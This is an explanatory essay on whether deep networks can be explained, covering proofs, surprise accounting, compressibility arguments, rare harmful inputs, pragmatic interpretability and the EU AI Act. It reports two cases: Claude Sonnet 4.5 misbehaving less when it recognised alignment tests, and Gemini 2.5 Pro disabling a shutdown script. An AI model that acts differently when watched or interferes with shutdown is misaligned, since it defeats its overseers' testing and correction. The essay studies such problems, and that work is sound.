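Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to compare explanations, which is stricter than judging which explanation looks more convincing. Their networks learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one, and earlier researchers had published two different accounts of how such networks do it. Neither account yielded a useful lower bound on accuracy. A new account, which incorporates elements of both, guaranteed at least 95%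 accuracy for 45% of the networks, though checking the guarantee was only three times faster than trying all 14,400 inputs.

Researchers had to write each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* shows how to construct one automatically from a crosscoder, treating interactions between dictionary entries as an error term. The bounds are informative for a single layer of neurons, but still too loose to guarantee anything about a whole model. Even with tighter bounds, it isn't clear what a proof about a chatbot should establish, because a correct reply in a conversation has no formal definition, unlike the largest of four numbers.

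### Counting the surprise that remains

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which supported the work on compact proofs, thinks provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, it argues that proofs are too strict because they must rule out every accidental interaction. For example, mathematicians can't prove that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but treating the digits as random gives that answer at once.

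ARC therefore proposes heuristic explanations, which assume there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out and can be revised when people find more. For the network that picks the largest of four numbers, such an explanation gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the bounds from the proofs. But these estimates can be too high or too low, so they don't guarantee anything.

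To judge these explanations, ARC adds up two quantities, both in bits:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}$$

The first counts the facts in the explanation that could have been otherwise. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour would still be by chance, given the explanation.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight yes-or-no inputs. A final OR gate joins two halves that take the same inputs. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations.

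| What the explanation points out | Bits for the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| the last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so 256 TRUEs carry 256 bits of surprise. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, which lowers the surprise to $256\log_2(4/3)$, or 106.25 bits. The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits to state and alone reduces the surprise by only slightly more than that. But together with the pattern of AND and OR gates, it shows that one half of the circuit is the negation of the other. For every input, one of the halves is therefore TRUE, so the surprise falls to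 zero.

Like the minimum description length principle, ARC's method adds the length of an explanation to the amount it leaves unexplained. The two can still favour different explanations. "It always outputs TRUE" is a very short and completely accurate description of the 256 answers, but it doesn't explain why this arrangement of gates produces them. ARC's method counts that as unexplained, so it measures how well an explanation accounts for the mechanism as well as the behaviour.

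The totals depend on what we regard as chance. The example assumes that AND and OR were equally likely at every gate, but there is no obvious equivalent for a trained network, whose weights result from long optimisation. ARC suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. If the two match, we have no reason to expect a better explanation. ARC also hopes to find explanations automatically, by adjusting their free parameters to minimise total surprise while the network trains.

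That method doesn't yet exist for large networks. According to *Low probability estimation*, ARC's researchers have since turned to theoretical work on simpler networks with random weights. They conjecture that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, an algorithm that uses the network's structure can estimate it at least as well.

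## Whether these limits make deep networks unexplainable

Nobody has a short, accurate account of everything a large network does, and some critics think nobody ever will. Their argument has five steps:

1. The behaviour of a capable network has no short exact description.
2. People can understand only short descriptions.
3. So no account that people can understand is exact.
4. Important uses of AI require an exact account.
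5. So people can't understand these networks well enough for important uses.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott gave this reasoning its strongest form in a 2025 commentary for AI Frontiers, though they applied it only to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network through its neurons and circuits. They point out that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while researchers want an explanation that a person can grasp, perhaps a paragraph of less than a kilobyte. They argue that if such a short explanation existed, engineers could probably make the model far smaller, and nobody would have needed such a large one. They quote a 2018 remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that if simple rules could tell whether an image contains a pedestrian, someone would have solved that problem long ago. They add that compression loses the unusual cases, which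 are often the ones where an AI system does harm.

### A paragraph or a hundred books

The argument works only if "short" means the same length in its first two steps. A terabyte of weights is eight trillion bits, which would take about 2,000 years to read day and night at the speed Suzuki and Wang assume. An explanation would have to be 2,000 times shorter than the weights to be readable in a year, and a billion times shorter to fit into a kilobyte.

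A capable network surely has no exact description as short as a paragraph, but people can understand much longer descriptions, as medical students do when they learn anatomy. A specialist can perhaps master a hundred books of 100,000 words each. An exact description of that length would be 25,000 times shorter than the weights. A chatbot still seems unlikely to have a description that short, if only because it has stored so many names, dates and quotations. So probably no single person can grasp an exact account of a large model. The argument is weaker where it assumes that one person has to grasp the whole account, and that the account has to be exact.

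### How regular trained networks are

A network's size is poor evidence that its behaviour is complicated, because the developer chooses the number of parameters. Gross and colleagues studied networks that pick the largest of four numbers. The description "it outputs the largest number" is right 99.92% of the time. An exact description would also have to cover the roughly 13,400 inputs, out of 16.8 million, that a typical network gets wrong. If those errors follow no pattern, just identifying the inputs takes about 157,000 bits, so nearly all of the exact description would cover 0.08% of the behaviour.

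Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that a short rule can make a large network unnecessary, and this rule does, since anyone can write a program that picks the largest of four numbers. It is harder to infer that a large network has no short explanation from the fact that nobody can manage without it. A short program may exist that nobody has found, or that runs too slowly to be useful. An explanation can also leave out stored facts that a replacement would need. Hinton's remark is good evidence that a paragraph of rules can't identify pedestrians, but much weaker evidence against a book-length explanation.

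Trained networks also can't be like random tables on the inputs they handle well. Someone who has seen a million entries of a random table knows nothing about the next one, but a good network gives correct answers to examples it never saw in training. Its behaviour must therefore follow patterns that the training examples share with the new ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further with their "explanatory view hypothesis", which holds that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. Success on new examples is better evidence that the explanations exist than that researchers can extract and understand them, because a real pattern can still be very long or involve concepts that nobody has learned.

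Regularity in the data also shortens the explanation. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) gives an example in which 1,000 measurements vary in only ten ways. If we ignore constant factors, a grid-based explanation of a smooth function with an error of 0.1 then needs about ten billion cells instead of $10^{1000}$. That is far fewer, but still too many for a person to read.

### Understanding a system in parts

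An engineer working on an airliner studies one part and what passes between it and its neighbours, and looks up the rest when necessary. No engineer has the complete description in mind, so it can be far longer than anything one person reads. Gauderis and colleagues call the property that makes this possible compositionality, which means that we can work out the meaning of the whole from the meanings of its parts and how they fit together.

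Explaining a system by dividing it into parts works if the parts interact in few ways. In a system of 1,000 parts, an engineer has 2,500 connections to study if each part interacts with five others, and 499,500 if every pair interacts. If the effect of each pair can also depend on a third part, there are 166 million combinations to consider. Gauderis and colleagues warn that researchers who divide a system badly can describe each part correctly and still not explain the whole.

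Researchers don't yet know whether large networks divide well into parts. Bushnaq and colleagues needed only about 2% of the parts in their decomposition at any one position in a text, which is encouraging, but their diagrams didn't show how the parts combine. Gao and colleagues could read whole circuits in networks with few connections, but these networks took 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones. Hendrycks and Hiscott expect that ordinary networks won't divide well because, like the weather or a brain, they consist of countless weak, non-linear connections. Models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, and Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude from this that the organisation between components matters more than the components. The same result could also mean that layers duplicate one another's work. Redundant parts make an explanation longer,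 but each may still be easy to understand.

An AI system could read a million pages of explanation and answer questions about them, but a person who accepts its answers depends on a second system that nobody can fully explain. This is less of a problem when the answers are easy to check. For example, if the AI system finds an input that makes the model misbehave, anyone can try that input.

Hendrycks and Hiscott think that networks can be at least partly explained, and they recommend working from the top down, as meteorologists do when they study pressure systems instead of molecules. In their preferred method, representation engineering, researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns. They report that this has made models more honest and harder to attack. But a summary at this level also leaves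 out unusual cases, so their objection about edge cases applies to it at least as much as to circuits.

They also cite the field's record. A 2020 paper found that maps meant to show which parts of an image mattered to a network barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values, so the maps can't have shown what the network had learned. In 2021, researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished on another dataset. A 2023 study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla took months to find the components behind one task, and they worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. These serious failures justify suspicion of any new method that has passed only easy tests, but they are failures of particular methods and don't show that no good explanation exists.

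### Uses that need only particular facts

Many questions about a model have answers much shorter than a description of the model. Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes two such cases in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). In the first, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations that corresponded to this recognition, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. The subtraction only partly suppressed the recognition, so 8% may not be the true rate, but understanding that one direction was enough to show that the 0% was misleading.

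The second case didn't require looking inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve math problems on a computer that would shut down partway through, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. This looked like an attempt to survive, but the DeepMind researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

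A fact can be short to state and still be very hard to establish. Checking that "this network never outputs 1" can be as hard as deciding whether a logical formula can ever be true. Claims that a model never does something are the best case for the view that important uses require exactness, because one exception refutes them. But such a claim has to be exact only about the behavior it rules out. "The model never gives a dose unless the prompt names a drug" could be exactly true, and useful, without predicting any dose.

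### One input in a million

To illustrate the objection about edge cases, suppose a model has a million equally likely inputs and gives a harmful response to exactly one of them. On an error scale from 0 to 1, the explanation "it is always harmless" has a worst-case error of 1, because it is completely wrong about that input, but its average error is only 0.000001. A standard that allowed an average error of 0.01 would accept this explanation even if there were 10,000 harmful inputs.

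A method that looks for the best short account will usually leave out the harmful input. Suppose the account has room for 20 more bits. Using them to identify the harmful input would lower the average error by 0.000001. Using them to state an ordinary pattern that corrects mistakes on 1% of inputs would lower it by 0.01, which is 10,000 times as much. People may have a similar bias, since Hendrycks and Hiscott quote the psychologist Bob Rehder's warning that trying to explain things leads learners to look for general patterns and overlook exceptions.

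The obvious remedy is to count some errors more than others. If $w(x)$ is the cost of a mistake about input $x$, the weighted error of an account $g$ of a model $f$ is

$$E_w(f,g)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[w(x)\,d(f(x),g(x))\big],$$

where $d$ is the gap between the model's output and the account's. Suppose an ordinary mistake costs 1. The table shows how the best use of the 20 bits depends on the cost of missing the harmful response.

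| Cost of missing the harmful response | Weighted error from omitting it | Weighted error from omitting the pattern | Better use of 20 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.01 | the pattern |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | either |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.01 | the harmful input |

Gauderis and colleagues allow for this in their framework, where the measure of error can be strict on the inputs that matter and loose elsewhere. This doesn't have to make the account longer, but someone has to know what to weight heavily. We could give a high weight to any harmful response without knowing what triggers it, but we'd still have to find an example before we could correct the account.

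A chatbot has far too many possible inputs to test them all, so testers have to take samples. If one input in a million causes harm, 100,000 random tests will miss it about 90% of the time, and when they do, the estimated weighted error will be zero whatever weight we chose. It takes about three million tests to have a 95% chance of finding one case. But if a tester correctly suspects that the harmful inputs all belong to a type of prompt that makes up a thousandth of all inputs, about 3,000 tests of that type are enough. Even incomplete knowledge of a model's inner workings could therefore be very valuable, because it can help testers choose which prompts to try.

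Rare failures also matter more than their frequency in past data suggests. At a rate of one in a million, a model that receives 100 million requests a day would give about 100 harmful responses a day. Someone who has discovered the trigger can use it in every request, so its frequency for that user rises from one in a million to 100%. An average over ordinary requests doesn't account for such deliberate use.

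### Readable models for high-stakes decisions

One response is to use models that people can read, which avoids the gap between model and explanation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin recommends this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Rudin argues that an explanation of a black box must sometimes be wrong, since an explanation that was always right could replace the model. The best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, and which may draw on more than 130 factors. A list of three rules based on age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate. It predicts another arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three.

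This is good advice wherever a readable model performs about as well. It fits Suzuki and Wang's conclusion that a completely faithful explanation may be possible where people accept a simpler model that performs worse. But a readable model can still confuse people, as the eight weights did in the apartment-price experiments of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues.

Nobody has a readable substitute for a chatbot, but Rudin's advice may still apply to part of a system that uses one. A lender could use a language model to extract an applicant's income and debts from documents, and then use a short scoring rule to decide whether to approve the loan. The extraction remains opaque, but an employee can check each extracted figure against the documents.

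### Explanations for a stated purpose

For systems that have no readable substitute, Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the behaviour that matters for an application, and designing rules for AI on the assumption that explanations will be incomplete. This is sensible whether or not their theorem applies. Even if a complete explanation existed, most people would want the answer to a particular question.

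Google DeepMind's interpretability team came to a similar view from experience. It gave up on completely reverse-engineering networks, a goal it calls "far out of reach", although it doesn't rule out that others will succeed. Its leader, Neel Nanda, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the most ambitious vision of the field is probably dead. The team now ties each project to a proxy task, an objective test on current models that stands in for a goal such as detecting deception. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses the Sonnet 4.5 case as an example of a simple method beating more complex ones.

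The team's reasons bear directly on rate-distortion measures. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and judged progress by how accurately they rebuilt activations from a given number of entries. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* concludes that nobody knew what the remaining error meant, or how small it had to be before SAEs became useful. The team learned more from specific tests. For example, it predicted that classifiers built on a few SAE entries would cope better with unfamiliar data, which proved mostly false. But SAEs were good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, such as a hidden goal. The natural language autoencoders that started from false descriptions also suggest that low error doesn't guarantee a good explanation, since they rebuilt activations almost as well as the control while producing hardly any plausible statements.

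A proxy task can only test for problems that someone has already thought of. The team gives the example of a lie detector that does well on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions, and would miss strategic deception. Auditing games reduce this problem, because one group hides a flaw in a model and another has to find it without knowing what it is. A commenter on the post objected more broadly that research aimed at visible results will miss the deep discoveries that only curiosity produces. The team accepts that this might be true and wants part of the field to keep doing open-ended research.

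### Continuing towards fuller understanding

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, defended the more ambitious goal in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He bet strongly that within five to ten years researchers would have an "MRI for AI", a scan that reveals a wide range of problems in a model. Anthropic aimed to detect most problems reliably by 2027. Amodei also estimated that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. Researchers had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, which would be about 3% of that total at most.

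A scan of this kind doesn't need an exact account of the network, so the argument from incompressibility doesn't rule it out. Hendrycks and Hiscott use the same comparison to support their own view, since a medical MRI shows which areas of the brain are active without tracing thoughts neuron by neuron. The two sides disagree more about whether studying small components is a good way to detect problems than about whether an exact, readable account is possible. Amodei wrote that every advance helps. This is true of detecting common problems, but a method that detects most problems could still miss the rarest and most dangerous ones.

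Natural language autoencoders have since helped AI auditors find a hidden motive, but auditors without access to the training data still failed at least 85% of the time. Shortly before 2027, detection still doesn't look reliable.

Amodei's later statements emphasize time more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for slower progress in AI capabilities and argues that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risks. Amodei argues that researchers can learn a great deal from current models, which was not true of the less advanced models of 2023. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they will hold it back if something looks wrong. Amodei still considers looking inside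 models important but no longer relies on it alone. That seems right as long as nobody knows how many problems a scan would miss.

### Rao's trilemma and the EU AI Act

Rao concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error in those explanations. Regulators would have to limit the complexity of models, accept some error, or give up on understandable explanations.

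The proof doesn't fully support this. It starts from the complexity gap theorem, which establishes that an account that is too short must be wrong about at least one input. From this, Rao derives a minimum worst-case error, equal to the smallest possible difference between the right output and any other. Rao then claims that this minimum grows as the model becomes more complex relative to what people can understand, but the minimum doesn't depend on that gap. If a model outputs whole percentages, the minimum is always one percentage point, which a regulator might well regard as negligible. If it outputs yes or no, the minimum is always 1, but the account may be wrong about only one input in a million.

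A weaker version of the trilemma holds. Suppose a model looks up its answers in a random table with twenty yes-or-no inputs, and people can understand an explanation of at most 10,000 bits. For nearly every such table, no explanation that short gets more than about 56% of the answers right. So no rule can guarantee short and accurate explanations for every possible model. However, regulators deal with trained models, and the trilemma doesn't establish how accurate a short explanation of a trained model can be.

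Rao also suggests that regulators check whether a requirement is feasible before they impose it. Anyone can show that a requirement is feasible by producing an explanation that meets it, but failing to find one doesn't show that the requirement is infeasible.

Rao thinks the European Union's AI Act is one of the laws that may have contradictory requirements. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The Act also requires these systems to be accurate, but this refers to how well the system does its job, not how closely an explanation matches the system. For example, a medical classifier can be right 99% of the time even if its explanations are bad.

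Article 13 mainly requires information such as the system's purpose, known risks and level of accuracy. Article 86 lets people significantly affected by certain high-risk decisions ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Neither article requires a complete account of the model or limits the explanation's error, so Rao's trilemma doesn't make them impossible to obey.

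The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but Article 13 doesn't apply yet. A July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

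The Act's weakness is almost the opposite of the one Rao describes, because it doesn't specify how faithful an explanation must be. A lender could choose among methods that give different factors for the same refusal. Another of Rao's proposals would help, which is to specify the relevant inputs, the tolerable error and the acceptable form of explanation for each purpose. For refused loans, a rule might cover applicants close to the threshold, allow at most four factors, and require that correcting those factors would change the decision in at least 95% of cases. An auditor could test this by running the model on altered applications, without understanding anything else about it.
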